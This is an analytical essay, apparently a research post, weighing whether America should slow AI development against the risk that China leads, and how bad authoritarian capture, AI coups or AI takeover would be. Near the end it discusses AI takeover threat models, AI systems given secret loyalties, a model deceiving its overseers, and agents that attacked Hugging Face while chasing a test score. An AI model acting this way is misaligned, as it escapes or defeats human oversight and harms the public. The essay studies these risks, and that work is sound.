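| 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These forecasts come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that even the law Amodei proposes would add less than half a year. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and Lifland thinks many years are necessary.

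The estimate of two to three days measures how much later dangerous AI arrives, not how much safer it is. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model better aligned and harder to steal, that model could be considerably safer even though the rest of the industry has barely slowed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell how much this has achieved.

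Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company will sometimes give up part of its lead without an accident to force it. But that was its lead over other American companies, which could keep working while it waited. Giving up part of America's lead over China would require all the leading American companies to slow down together, and the government would probably have to make them.

A national project would avoid competition between companies, but not with China. Martin and colleagues think that such a project could devote as much research to alignment as it wanted, but they expect intense pressure to cut corners if alignment proved harder than expected or a rival caught up. Slowing down would then be hardest when the extra time was most valuable. They cite the Manhattan Project, where the urgency of war overrode safety concerns despite the safeguards.

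## Whether slowing would give China the lead

Slowing down may lower the risk of misaligned takeover, but it can also raise the risk of authoritarian capture. How much it raises that risk depends on what kind of slowing people have in mind and on how China responds. The debate often merges four policies that would have very different effects:

| Policy | What America gives up | Effect on the chance of capture |
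|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that add a few percent to the cost of training a model | Days of its lead | Almost none |
| Spending part of the lead on safety work | As many months as it chooses | Small, if it has measured the lead correctly |
| A long halt by America alone | Its whole lead in models | Possibly large |
| A slowdown by both countries | Little or nothing, if both comply | Lower or higher, depending on the terms and on cheating |

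An argument against one of these policies may not apply to the others. For example, China could overtake the United States if the United States stopped AI development for ten years, but that is no reason to oppose a safety test that takes a week.

### The gap in late 2026

America's lead over China is much larger in computing power than in models. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that it will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They think Huawei will improve a great deal by 2030 but probably won't catch up, because American export controls limit what it can build. Epoch AI, the research group that published their estimate, calculates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if China cannot get foreign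 memory chips.

The largest data centres differ by a similar amount. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest in China. It has roughly 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and they expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

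But China can use more chips than Huawei makes, because Chinese companies also run Nvidia chips. They bought some before the export controls, smuggled others and rented more in foreign data centres. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips entering China through Malaysia.

The gap between American and Chinese models is narrow. In March 2026, an Anthropic model led the Arena leaderboard with 1,503 points, and a model from the Chinese company ByteDance had 1,464, according to figures from Stanford's AI Index reported by The Next Web (2026). Arena asks people to choose between two models' answers and turns their choices into ratings like those in chess. A 39-point gap means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. But Arena mostly measures how well a model answers questions, and the American lead may be larger on long tasks such as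 AI research, which matter more for reaching superintelligence.

Newer estimates give the gap in months. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Parekh likewise describes the American lead as growing to nine months, from between three and six. He says this is because Washington and the American labs moved in November to block smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation all at once. The nine-month figure is therefore partly a forecast of how well these restrictions will work. If Chinese companies find ways around them, as they did with earlier controls, the lead could stay nearer to three months.

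### What safety rules would cost

In November 2025, Scott Alexander calculated on Astral Codex Ten how much safety rules would shrink America's advantage over China. He considered laws like California's SB 53, which require the largest AI companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could cause mass casualties.

He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, at $5 million and $15 million. A large company might spend $25 million on the same work. Training GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about a thousandth to the cost of training. People at AI companies told him that most of the added cost would come from delay, staff and complexity, and suggested 1% overall. He allowed another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.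 With that 2% added, if America could train a model 10 times bigger than China's best without the rules, it could train one about 9.8 times bigger with them.

Selling chips to China would reduce America's lead far more. Alexander used projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington let China buy the chip that offered the most performance for its price, America would add only about twice as much.

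Each doubling of computing power improves models by roughly the same amount, so America's lead in time depends on the logarithm of its computing advantage. Falling from a 10-fold advantage to 9.8-fold would shorten the lead by about 1%, while falling from 10-fold to 2-fold would shorten it by about 70%. Alexander thought a tenfold advantage gave America a lead of one to two years. On that estimate, the rules would shorten America's lead by three to six days and the chip sales would shorten it by 8 to 17 months.

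A year later, his inputs have held up unevenly:

| Input | November 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage in new computing power | 10-fold with smuggling, 31-fold without | About 25-fold, comparing only Nvidia and Huawei |
| Cost of safety rules | 1–2% of training | Similar for disclosure and testing laws, but months for newer proposals |
| Chip sales to China | America's best-value chip under discussion | A second-tier chip on sale, with few orders |
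| Lead in models | One to two years | Three to nine months |

The advantage in computing power is at least as large as he assumed, but the rules now under discussion go well beyond the ones whose cost he estimated. He foresaw that people might seek rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially, and within a year Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to develop the next. That proposal would use up part of the lead, and a calculation about 1% or 2% can't show that doing so is safe.

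Alexander also considered the possibility that he was wrong by a factor of ten, and that ten separate measures would each add 10% to training costs. Together they would multiply the cost by 2.6 and use up about 40% of the lead. A government could therefore pass several expensive rules and stay ahead, but there is a limit to how many.

Chip sales have not had the effect he feared, mainly because China has bought so few chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including those on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

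America's lead over China in models is much shorter than Alexander estimated, although its advantage in computing power is not. Smuggling, renting and copying probably explain much of the difference, and the lead should grow if the new restrictions stop them. Small safety rules are no more dangerous with a shorter lead, since they still use up only about 1% of it, but America has fewer months in which it could slow down without losing the lead.

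Some safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. One stolen model could give China several months of progress, so a rule that prevented a single theft would easily make up for a 2% rise in costs.

### If America stops alone

Giving up part of the American lead to slow down is riskier than passing small safety rules, mostly because a government that overestimates its lead could accidentally fall behind. Estimates of the lead range from three to nine months, so the government could reduce this risk by waiting in stages and checking after each one how far Chinese models have advanced. The delay might also shrink the lead less than it seems, since Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies moved more slowly.

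If America alone halted for a long time, China would probably catch up with the frozen American frontier within a year. It would then have to develop superintelligence without anyone to follow and with a fraction of America's chips. American companies could also keep building data centres during a halt on new models. If Huawei's output does fall to 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, America would have an even larger advantage in computing power when it resumed after two years, and might retake the lead.

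Relying on that plan is dangerous. All the stored-up computing power would go into new models at once, so they could improve faster than researchers could study them. And if China had automated AI research in the meantime, its models might be improving too quickly for America to catch up.

America's advantage in chips would protect its lead less the longer a halt lasted. According to Astral Codex Ten, China expects to need about ten years to match American chip production. It already has plenty of electricity, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) describes how its vast programme of new power stations could help it narrow the gap. Electricity is of little use without chips, but if China had both after a ten-year American halt, it would be very hard to overtake.

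All this assumes that China carries on. Suppose that America halts for several years, and that the chance of capture is 50% if China carries on and 5% if it stops too. The overall chance of capture is then about 46% if there is a 10% chance that China stops, and 14% if there is an 80% chance. In the earlier worked example, slowing was better than racing as long as the chance of capture after slowing stayed below about 31%. On these numbers, America should halt only if it thinks there is at least a 42% chance that China will do the same. Two people who agree about chips, models and the risk of takeover could therefore still disagree about a halt because they disagree about whether China would follow.

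### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Much of the evidence suggests that China's leaders are not trying to reach superintelligence first. Astral Codex Ten describes a strategy that some observers call "fast follow". Under this strategy, China accepts that its models will lag by a year or two while it builds up its chip industry, and tries to win by using AI more widely. A weaker Chinese AI that runs factories, robots, drones and missile targeting could be worth more than a smarter American one that only answers questions in a data centre.

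Alexander infers that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence. If they did, they would be more worried about America getting there a year or two earlier, since a lead in robots would not help much against it. He names Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI company DeepSeek, as an exception. He says his account rests mostly on personal conversations, though two other analysts reached similar conclusions. It describes China's strategy in 2025.

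The lack of orders for the H200 fits this account. A government that expected superintelligence within three years would want every chip it could get, while one planning for the next ten might prefer its companies to buy Huawei's chips so that Huawei could improve. Bessent gives the second explanation, saying that China is trying to build its own chips and is probably many years behind. However, he was defending his government's export policy at the time. Until recently, Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad, which made the H200 easier to turn down.

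China's recent models are the best evidence that slowing would give it the lead. The Next Web reports that DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, and that the two countries have traded the lead several times since. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, report that three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models. Companies that do this clearly want to be near the front. But extraction is mainly a way of keeping up, so this evidence fits a fast follower as well as a country racing to be first.

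China's intentions are hard to read from its behaviour because a country with so few advanced chips would look like a follower even if it desperately wanted to win. Private investors put 23 times as much money into AI in the United States as in China, which may reflect a lack of interest in superintelligence or only a lack of chips to spend the money on. China's refusal of the H200 chip is valuable evidence because it is one of the few cases where China could have had more computing power and apparently didn't want it.

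Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". An American sprint could change that, and in 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended one, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Chinese leaders might also decide to race if America stopped, because suddenly being ahead would give them a chance to win that they had not had before. China's present restraint therefore supports the case for a short American delay, but it is weak evidence about what China would do during a long one.

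### What Beijing has said

Beijing reacted with hostility to Amodei's September essay, but news reports differ on which ministry replied. Stan, citing the state-run *Global Times*, attributes one reply to the commerce ministry, which saw the essay as more evidence that America wants "technological hegemony in AI". Castillo and Chan of the Associated Press attribute the official reply to the foreign ministry. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together on AI.

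In their account, the commerce ministry was answering the accusations about extracting abilities from American models. It called them groundless and said the United States wanted to monopolize the AI industry. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) carried that ministry's rejection of American allegations on 10 September, two days before Amodei published his essay. The remark about hegemony may have been a later comment on the essay, or the *Global Times* may have applied an earlier complaint to it. Neither ministry's reported reply addressed whether China would slow down if America did.

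Liu Shaoshan, a researcher Stan quotes, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". This should worry Amodei's supporters, because an American who warns that the leader in AI will dominate the world also gives Beijing a reason to want the lead.

The two governments have begun to talk despite this. At a summit in late September, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it wasn't clear what would count as an incident. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). In November, Bessent said the two sides would also share methods for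 testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and always keep it under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The Chinese word for "security", *anquan*, also means "safety", so statements like this can refer to runaway AI, foreign hackers or threats to the Party's rule. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

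Xi can easily favour coordination, since the country that is behind gains most if everybody slows down. His words are weak evidence that China would honour an agreement, but they count against the assumption that Beijing would refuse even to discuss one. At Shenzhen it was the American president who ruled out global limits. Ng (2026) adds in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

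So far the talks have produced nothing that would slow either country down. Sharing test methods could still help later, because the two governments can't agree to stop at a dangerous level of capability unless they agree on how to measure it.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

An agreement is harder to keep in a prisoner's dilemma than in a stag hunt, the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, though both would prefer that neither did. In a stag hunt, each side holds back if it trusts the other to do the same. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, but may each chase a hare if they doubt the others.

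The weights that people give to takeover and capture determine which game they think America is playing. The next table uses the scale on which extinction is 0 and a future led by democracies is 1. Suppose that America would win 80% of races in which both countries took part, that a country racing alone would certainly win unless its AI took over, and that if neither raced and there was no takeover, nobody would dominate and the future would be worth 0.95 to America. In the last three rows, the risk of takeover is 10% if neither country races, 30% if one does and 40% if both do:

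| Views | Neither races | Only America races | Only China races | Both race | What America should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk is always 1%, captured future worth 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.89 | Race, whatever China does |
| Racing is dangerous, captured future worth 0 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.48 | Hold back if at least 76% sure that China will |
| Racing is dangerous, captured future worth 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.54 | Hold back if at least 55% sure that China will |
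| Racing is dangerous, captured future worth 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.59 | Hold back, whatever China does |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. It fits someone like Andreessen, who sees almost no danger of takeover and so has no reason to hold back even if China does. Once racing adds enough risk of takeover, the game becomes a stag hunt. If the risk is 10% when neither country races, that happens once the risk when only one country races exceeds about 14.5%.

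The worse someone thinks life under the CCP would be, the more America needs to trust China before holding back, though the game remains a stag hunt and doesn't revert to a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks a captured future is worth nothing should want to be 76% sure that China will hold back too, which in practice would require very good inspections. If they value that future at 0.9 instead, they should favor holding back without any assurance, because a second country joining the race would then add more danger than it removes.

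A version of this table for China might assume that it faces the same risks of takeover, and that it values an American victory at 0.5 and a future that nobody dominates at 0.95. If neither country races, the result is worth 0.86 to China, compared with 0.70 if China races alone. If America races, China gets 0.36 by racing too and 0.35 by holding back. The difference is small because China is behind and would probably lose. On these assumptions, China should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 6% chance that America will too.

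The result changes if China expects America to use the slowdown to stay ahead. Suppose both countries slow down and the risk of takeover drops to 10%, but America still reaches superintelligence first 80% of the time and dominates. Slowing down is then worth 0.54 to China, less than the 0.70 it could get by secretly racing. China now faces a prisoner's dilemma even though the risks of takeover are the same, while America, which expects to win the slow race, sees no reason for either country to cheat.

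American policy currently points towards that kind of slowdown. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by Castillo and Chan, asks how cooperation on safety would look to Beijing if Washington restricts China's access to computing power at the same time. An agreement would be easier to keep if it also set out what happens at the end, for example by promising China a share of the benefits and some protection from American domination. America would have to give up part of its prize, which supporters of racing may find hard to accept, but China would have less reason to cheat.

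### The odds of an agreement

In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Scott Alexander estimates that if the United States decided it wanted a pause now and approached China, there would be a 15% chance that the talks would produce a well-designed one, meaning one that satisfied both countries and most people who work on AI safety. He thinks there is about a 40% chance that the two countries will agree to such a pause before AI becomes unstoppable.

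The second estimate is higher, even though it allows for America never asking, because there is more time for minds to change. He sees a 50% chance of a "warning shot", an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. A later president might also be keener on a pause than Trump is.

Alexander's main reason for hoping that China would agree to slow down is that it is losing the race, so almost anything that buys time is in its interest. Its leaders have also said officially that they worry about AI, mostly about unemployment but sometimes about human survival. But a country that wants time to catch up may sign an agreement without meaning to keep it for long.

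The reasons for pessimism concern both governments. China experts in Washington told him that Beijing is infamous as a bad negotiating partner that never agrees to anything. He expects the Trump administration to mishandle the talks even if it wants them to succeed, and American technology companies to lobby against a deal. The plans for checking compliance might have unnoticed flaws, or leaders might not trust them even if they worked. An agreement with "pause" in its title might also be a weak compromise that made things worse. Another reason is Aschenbrenner's objection that each side would cheat because the prize is control of the world.

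Alexander favours a slowdown in which the United States and China monitor each other's data centres and train new models at an agreed rate, so that researchers can test each generation thoroughly before the next. He thinks this could gain 20 to 50 years. He is less hopeful about a complete stop, because better algorithms would eventually let small groups outside American and Chinese control build dangerous AI with modest resources. A slowdown would eventually face the same problem, but by then the two governments would have more advanced AI of their own.

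Events since June give reasons both to raise and to lower his 15% estimate. The two governments now have a regular dialogue and an incident channel, which should make talks about a pause somewhat easier. But the estimate assumes that America wants a pause, and Trump's rejection of global rules suggests that it doesn't.

Odds as low as 15% are a poor reason to refuse to negotiate, because America would still have its lead if the talks failed, provided that it had kept working in the meantime. Such low odds are a better reason not to halt first and hope that China follows. In the example of a long American halt, stopping first was worthwhile only if there was at least a 42% chance that China would stop too. In niplav's model, the threshold for a joint project is much lower, at about 13%, because America loses so little by giving up the race. Alexander's 15% is above niplav's threshold but well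 below 42%, so the case for stopping first depends less on the exact odds than on how much would be lost if China carried on.

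## How bad authoritarian capture would be

How much America would lose if China carried on and won depends on what life would be like under a Chinese Communist Party with a superintelligence. If extinction is 0 and a future led by democracies is 1, defensible values for that future range from almost 1 to below 0. In the earlier worked example, racing beats slowing if the value is under about 0.73, so two people who agree about everything except this value can disagree about racing.

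### A comfortable future that stops improving

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) expects most people in such a future to live fairly well. OscarD works on international AI governance, claims no special expertise on China and judges outcomes mainly by how much welfare they contain. OscarD argues that governments repress people because they fear losing power. A party with a superintelligence would know that nobody could overthrow it, so it might tolerate protest and dissident speech and use tiny drones to stop anyone who turned violent. Central planning might also work better than it used to, because a superintelligence could process the information that markets process now. The party would at least be likely to avoid a blunder like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions.

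OscarD isn't confident about the first point. Dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control once they were secure, and free speech is worth less when it can't change anything. The treatment of minorities is harder to accept. Tibetans and Uyghurs would be a tiny share of the trillions of beings who might eventually live, so their persecution would hardly affect the total. But they might be so few partly because the state had assimilated them by force. OscarD acknowledges that authoritarian capture looks considerably worse to anyone who values rights, democracy or diversity for their own sake.

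OscarD thinks a future under the CCP would miss most of its potential value, even with high average welfare. Over the past few centuries, people have come to take more account of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and much more moral progress may follow. Future societies might, for example, have to decide how to treat vast numbers of digital minds. OscarD expects a few Party leaders to keep nearly all the power, and thinks liberal democracies are far better at taking strange new ideas seriously. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's culture but is far more liberal, which suggests that the problem is the system of government rather than Chinese values.

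Aschenbrenner's case for democracy, that it lets people discover their mistakes, leads to a similar conclusion without assuming that Western values are right. But it doesn't show how much would be lost, which depends on how mistaken the Party's values are and whether they would stay the same. In the comments on OscarD's essay, the user titotal objects that the worldview of China's leaders has changed massively several times within a century. OscarD replies that a superintelligence could be used to prevent further change unless the people in power deliberately welcomed it. Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, thinks that if power is concentrated, the most important question is how its holders prefer to work out what to do, including whether they would try to become wiser. Outsiders have very little evidence about that.

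### Why niplav chose a higher value

In niplav's model, a future in which China wins a race is worth about 84% as much as one in which America wins.

One reason is that most Chinese citizens work, shop and spend time with family and friends, and niplav would not give up a tenth of a lifespan to avoid living like that. China has also lifted an enormous number of people out of poverty, and Xi Jinping doesn't strike niplav as being as malevolent as the worst dictators in history. niplav calls the persecution of the Uyghurs a glaring exception and leaves it out of the estimate.

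Survey data partly support this. One of OscarD's commenters points out that people in China rate their lives at 5.92 in the World Happiness Report, against 6.67 in Taiwan and 6.04 in South Korea. China came top of a 2023 Ipsos survey, but that survey was online and so missed many poorer people. But China's government still needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers. OscarD worries that a state with a superintelligence would have less reason to look after people who were no longer economically useful and had no vote.

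niplav's other main reason is about the distant future. Like OscarD, niplav thinks that most of the value lies in what humanity does after long reflection on its values, when it spreads through the universe. But niplav expects almost all governments to do badly at this, including democratic ones. The next table shows why that matters so much. It assumes that a society which reflects well achieves the best possible future, and that one which doesn't achieves a pleasant future worth 1% as much:

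| Chance that democracies reach the best future | Chance that the CCP does | Relative value of the CCP's future |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.52 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.40 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.67 |

The Party is less likely to reach the best future in the last row than in the first, but the relative value is almost five times higher because democracies also do so badly in the last row. So someone who argues that capture would be nearly as bad as extinction because it wastes humanity's potential has to show that democracies would probably not waste it. OscarD gives some reasons to expect democracies to do better, but says the size of the difference is quite uncertain.

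### Survival, potential and cruelty

People who care mainly about survival consider capture far better than extinction. Scott Alexander takes this position in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten). He thinks Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, which the owner of an aligned superintelligence would not have to fear. As long as the ruler isn't a sadist, Alexander doesn't think it is worth lowering humanity's chance of survival at all to affect whether Beijing, Washington or a technology company is in control. That implies a relative value of very nearly 1, at which fear of capture justifies almost no extra risk from racing.

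Fear of revolt only partly explains the camps. The Party also used them to change what people believed and how they practised their religion, and a government that wants to control what its citizens believe may still want to when nothing threatens its power. OscarD gives another reason for disagreeing with Alexander, arguing that some rulers are much more likely than others to encourage moral reflection.

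In a LessWrong discussion, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one participant argues that survival has a further advantage, because people living under a terrible regime might one day escape it, while extinction removes that chance forever. Lock-in would remove most of that chance too, so the argument is strongest for someone who doubts that a superintelligence could keep any regime in power permanently. The participant makes an exception for futures with something like endless torture, which would be as bad as extinction or worse.

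Even a small risk of cruelty on a vast scale can dominate the estimate. Suppose that a captured future is ordinarily worth 0.8, but has a 5% chance of producing so much suffering that it is worth −20. Its average value is −0.24, which is worse than extinction. But the risk of cruelty is a reason to race only if it is higher under the CCP. With the same 5% risk, an American-led future that was otherwise worth 1 would average −0.05. Someone who believed that would have little reason to want anyone to build a superintelligence that people control.

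It isn't obvious which country would carry the greater risk. Wei Dai, commenting on OscarD's essay, notes that the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment is more common in the West. Wei Dai also fears that Western groups might break away with vast computing power and govern themselves, and might slightly prefer a future dominated by the CCP. Another commenter thinks an American-led future could vary more, which would make both the best and the very worst outcomes more likely.

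David Althaus replied to Wei Dai with contrary survey results. He and his colleagues asked people in six countries whether they would create a system that made deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and whether humanity should create hell if it didn't exist. Respondents counted as consistently endorsing such statements only if they also chose "forever" when asked how long the pain should last and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. About 16–19% of Chinese respondents did so, compared with about 10–14% of Americans.

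The researchers excluded almost two thirds of the sample for failing attention checks, admitting to dishonest answers, giving impossible birth years or contradicting themselves, which left 1,084 people. Wei Dai pointed out that the discarded Chinese answers looked especially careless, so the remaining ones might be less reliable too. Clare Harris, who analysed the data, replied that people who clicked at random would rarely have met all the conditions, and that the share of respondents who met them was about the same without any filtering.

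The comparison between the two countries is still weak. If the 1,084 people were spread evenly, there would be about 180 from each country, and a gap of five or six percentage points could easily be due to chance. The respondents were also ordinary people answering abstract questions online. Under a dictatorship the attitudes of a few rulers would matter much more, and the survey didn't measure those. The survey is a reason to take the risk of extreme cruelty seriously in both countries, but not a reason to rank a Chinese-led future as worse than extinction and an American-led one as better.

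### Whether China would keep control of its AI

All these estimates assume that a Chinese superintelligence would obey the Party. The CCP would arguably be unusually careful to ensure this. A party whose first aim is to stay in power should see an AI that might disobey it as a rival, and it already places its own people inside companies to watch for threats. According to one of OscarD's commenters, Geoffrey Hinton said after a trip to China that he had met a Politburo member who took AI takeover very seriously. Hinton also reportedly said he thought China was more likely than America to act on the danger.

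The Party could also act decisively if it were convinced that advanced AI threatened human existence. niplav thinks that if Xi came to believe this, the view could spread through the whole Chinese government and lead to strict limits, while in America the issue would immediately become partisan. China might also run a single national project, which would remove the competition between companies that pushes American labs to hurry. OscarD accepts this but thinks the effect is fairly weak.

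A government that wants to stop a rogue AI still needs somebody to notice it and dare to report it. OscarD's impression is that far fewer people in China understand the risk deeply. Officials in authoritarian states also have strong reasons to hide bad news. Soviet authorities were slow to admit what had happened at Chernobyl, and in January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. A Chinese engineer who suspected that a model was deceiving its overseers would have to tell superiors who might already have promised success. American companies miss warnings too. OpenAI took 12 days to identify its own agents, but it then let outsiders investigate and publish what they found.

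China is also behind, so if it did take the lead, the race would probably be close. OscarD thinks both countries would then be too worried about falling behind to do careful alignment work. The danger would come as much from the race as from China's system of government. A Chinese project that overtook America seems somewhat more likely to lose control than an American project with a comfortable lead, though nobody has measured the difference.

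The possibility that China would be more likely to lose control of superintelligence matters most to people who think life under the Party would be tolerable. If a captured future is worth 0.9, raising the chance that China loses control from 10% to 40% lowers the value of a Chinese victory from 0.81 to 0.54. If a captured future is worth only 0.1, the same change lowers it from 0.09 to 0.06. Someone who isn't afraid of Chinese rule could still want America to build superintelligence first because American developers might be more careful. But they should also want America to share its safety research with Beijing, which would reduce the same danger without speeding up the race.

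### A coup by the American winner

The democratic future scores 1 on this scale, but an American victory doesn't guarantee one. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a paper in 2025 on how small groups could use AI to seize power, which Davidson discussed with 80,000 Hours when it came out. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* lists Davidson's three routes to seizing power. In the first, "singular loyalties", AI systems that openly obey one leader replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order. In the second, "secret loyalties", someone builds a hidden allegiance into AI systems that everyone else trusts. In the third, "exclusive access", a few people keep the most capable systems for themselves.

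Davidson puts the chance of such a coup at about 10% over 30 years. niplav gives a 35% chance that, if the American government builds transformative AI, the people in charge of the AI would ignore the public and take all the power. The estimates are compatible because niplav's applies only in that case.

OscarD answers that a risk of losing democracy is better than having none to begin with. That is right as a comparison of the two winners. If an American dictatorship and a Chinese one are both worth 0.5, and the chance of an American coup is 35%, an American victory is still worth 0.825. But the risk reduces what a race can win, and the race itself might increase it. The table adds coups to the worked example, in which racing raises the risk of takeover from 10% to 20% and cuts the risk of capture from 50% to 10%:

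| Chance of an American coup if the US races | Chance if it slows | Value of racing | Value of slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 35% | 35% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 35% | 10% | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The percentages apply to futures in which neither an AI nor the CCP has taken over. If America's speed doesn't affect the chance of a coup, racing is better than slowing until that chance reaches about 63%. In the last row, where racing makes a coup much more likely, slowing is slightly better.

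Racing could plausibly have that effect. A secret national project would give a few people control of the best systems, and a government that believed it was in a race for survival could dismiss legal objections as delays. Slowing down would give Congress and the courts more time to write rules, and auditors more time to look for hidden loyalties in AI systems. But slowing down wouldn't automatically help. If the government did it by closing every project except one, the people who ran that project would have more power than before, as they do in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Requiring AI systems to refuse illegal orders and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones would reduce the danger whether the government raced or slowed down.

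### When people are worse than AI

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by a person or a small group. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour. Someone who seizes the world is also likely to be worse than the average person, and might be vengeful or sadistic in a way that an AI with strange goals would not.

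An AI that had taken over would also be a bad example of its kind, since its training must have failed. Davidson thinks the training would mainly have failed to make the AI willing to accept human control. Its developers might still have given it fairly good values, in which case it could take power and then create a future people would recognise as valuable.

He himself raises a strong counterargument, which is that companies increasingly train AI on long automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness, and an AI with the resulting drives might fill the future with something worthless to humans. That trend has continued since he wrote. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were trying to get a good score on a test, so they resemble the AI in this counterargument more than the polite chatbots on which he based much of his optimism.

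In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one participant objected that an AI takeover is far more likely than authoritarian capture to end in extinction, because almost nobody wants humanity to die out and most of what people want, whether love or obedience, involves other people. Another replied that a dictator with absolute power could replace other people with AI companions who were funnier, friendlier and more attractive. Extinction still seems less likely under such a dictator than under an AI that never valued people at all, although no dictator has ever had the option of replacing people in this way.

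If Davidson is right that a takeover by AI could go fairly well, the case for racing gets stronger for someone who fears Chinese rule, even though there would be less to gain from humans staying in control. Giving a takeover the same value as a captured future, 0.5, raises racing in the worked example from 0.76 to 0.86 but slowing only from 0.675 to 0.725. Racing gains more because it carries the higher risk of takeover, and a takeover now counts as less bad. The result could change if racing also made an American coup more likely, because Davidson's reasons for fearing a human ruler apply to American rulers as much as to Chinese ones.

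### Tyranny through a halt

A worldwide halt would need enforcement, and an authority strong enough to stop everyone from building superintelligence might be strong enough to oppress them. Suppose a halt has a 10% risk of takeover and, if there is no takeover, a 14% risk of capture. If a captured future is worth 0.5, the halt is worth about 0.84, compared with 0.76 for racing. But if enforcement could also lead to a permanent tyranny as bad as capture, the halt would be no better than racing once the chance of such a tyranny, given neither takeover nor capture, reached about 20%.

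How intrusive enforcement would have to be depends mainly on how much computing power dangerous AI needs. A treaty that covered a few enormous data centres would affect ordinary people very little. But if, during a halt, algorithms kept improving at the threefold yearly rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 after five years and fewer than two after ten. Inspectors would then have to watch small offices and homes, or governments would have to control what research on algorithms scientists may do and publish.

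A participant in the LessWrong discussion saw a similar problem with other technologies that make attack easier than defence, because every adequate government response seemed to require a "dystopian totalitarian surveillance state". They suggested that people instead let each other's AI systems scan their computers for agreed threats and report nothing else. This could protect privacy much better than human inspectors would. But everyone would have to trust the scanning software, and whoever decided what counted as a threat could later include political dissent.

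The form of the agreement matters too. Bryan Caplan thought lasting totalitarianism was much more likely under a single world government than if the number of independent countries didn't fall. By that reasoning, a treaty under which America and China inspect each other is much safer than a single global authority, because neither could use the inspections to rule the other.

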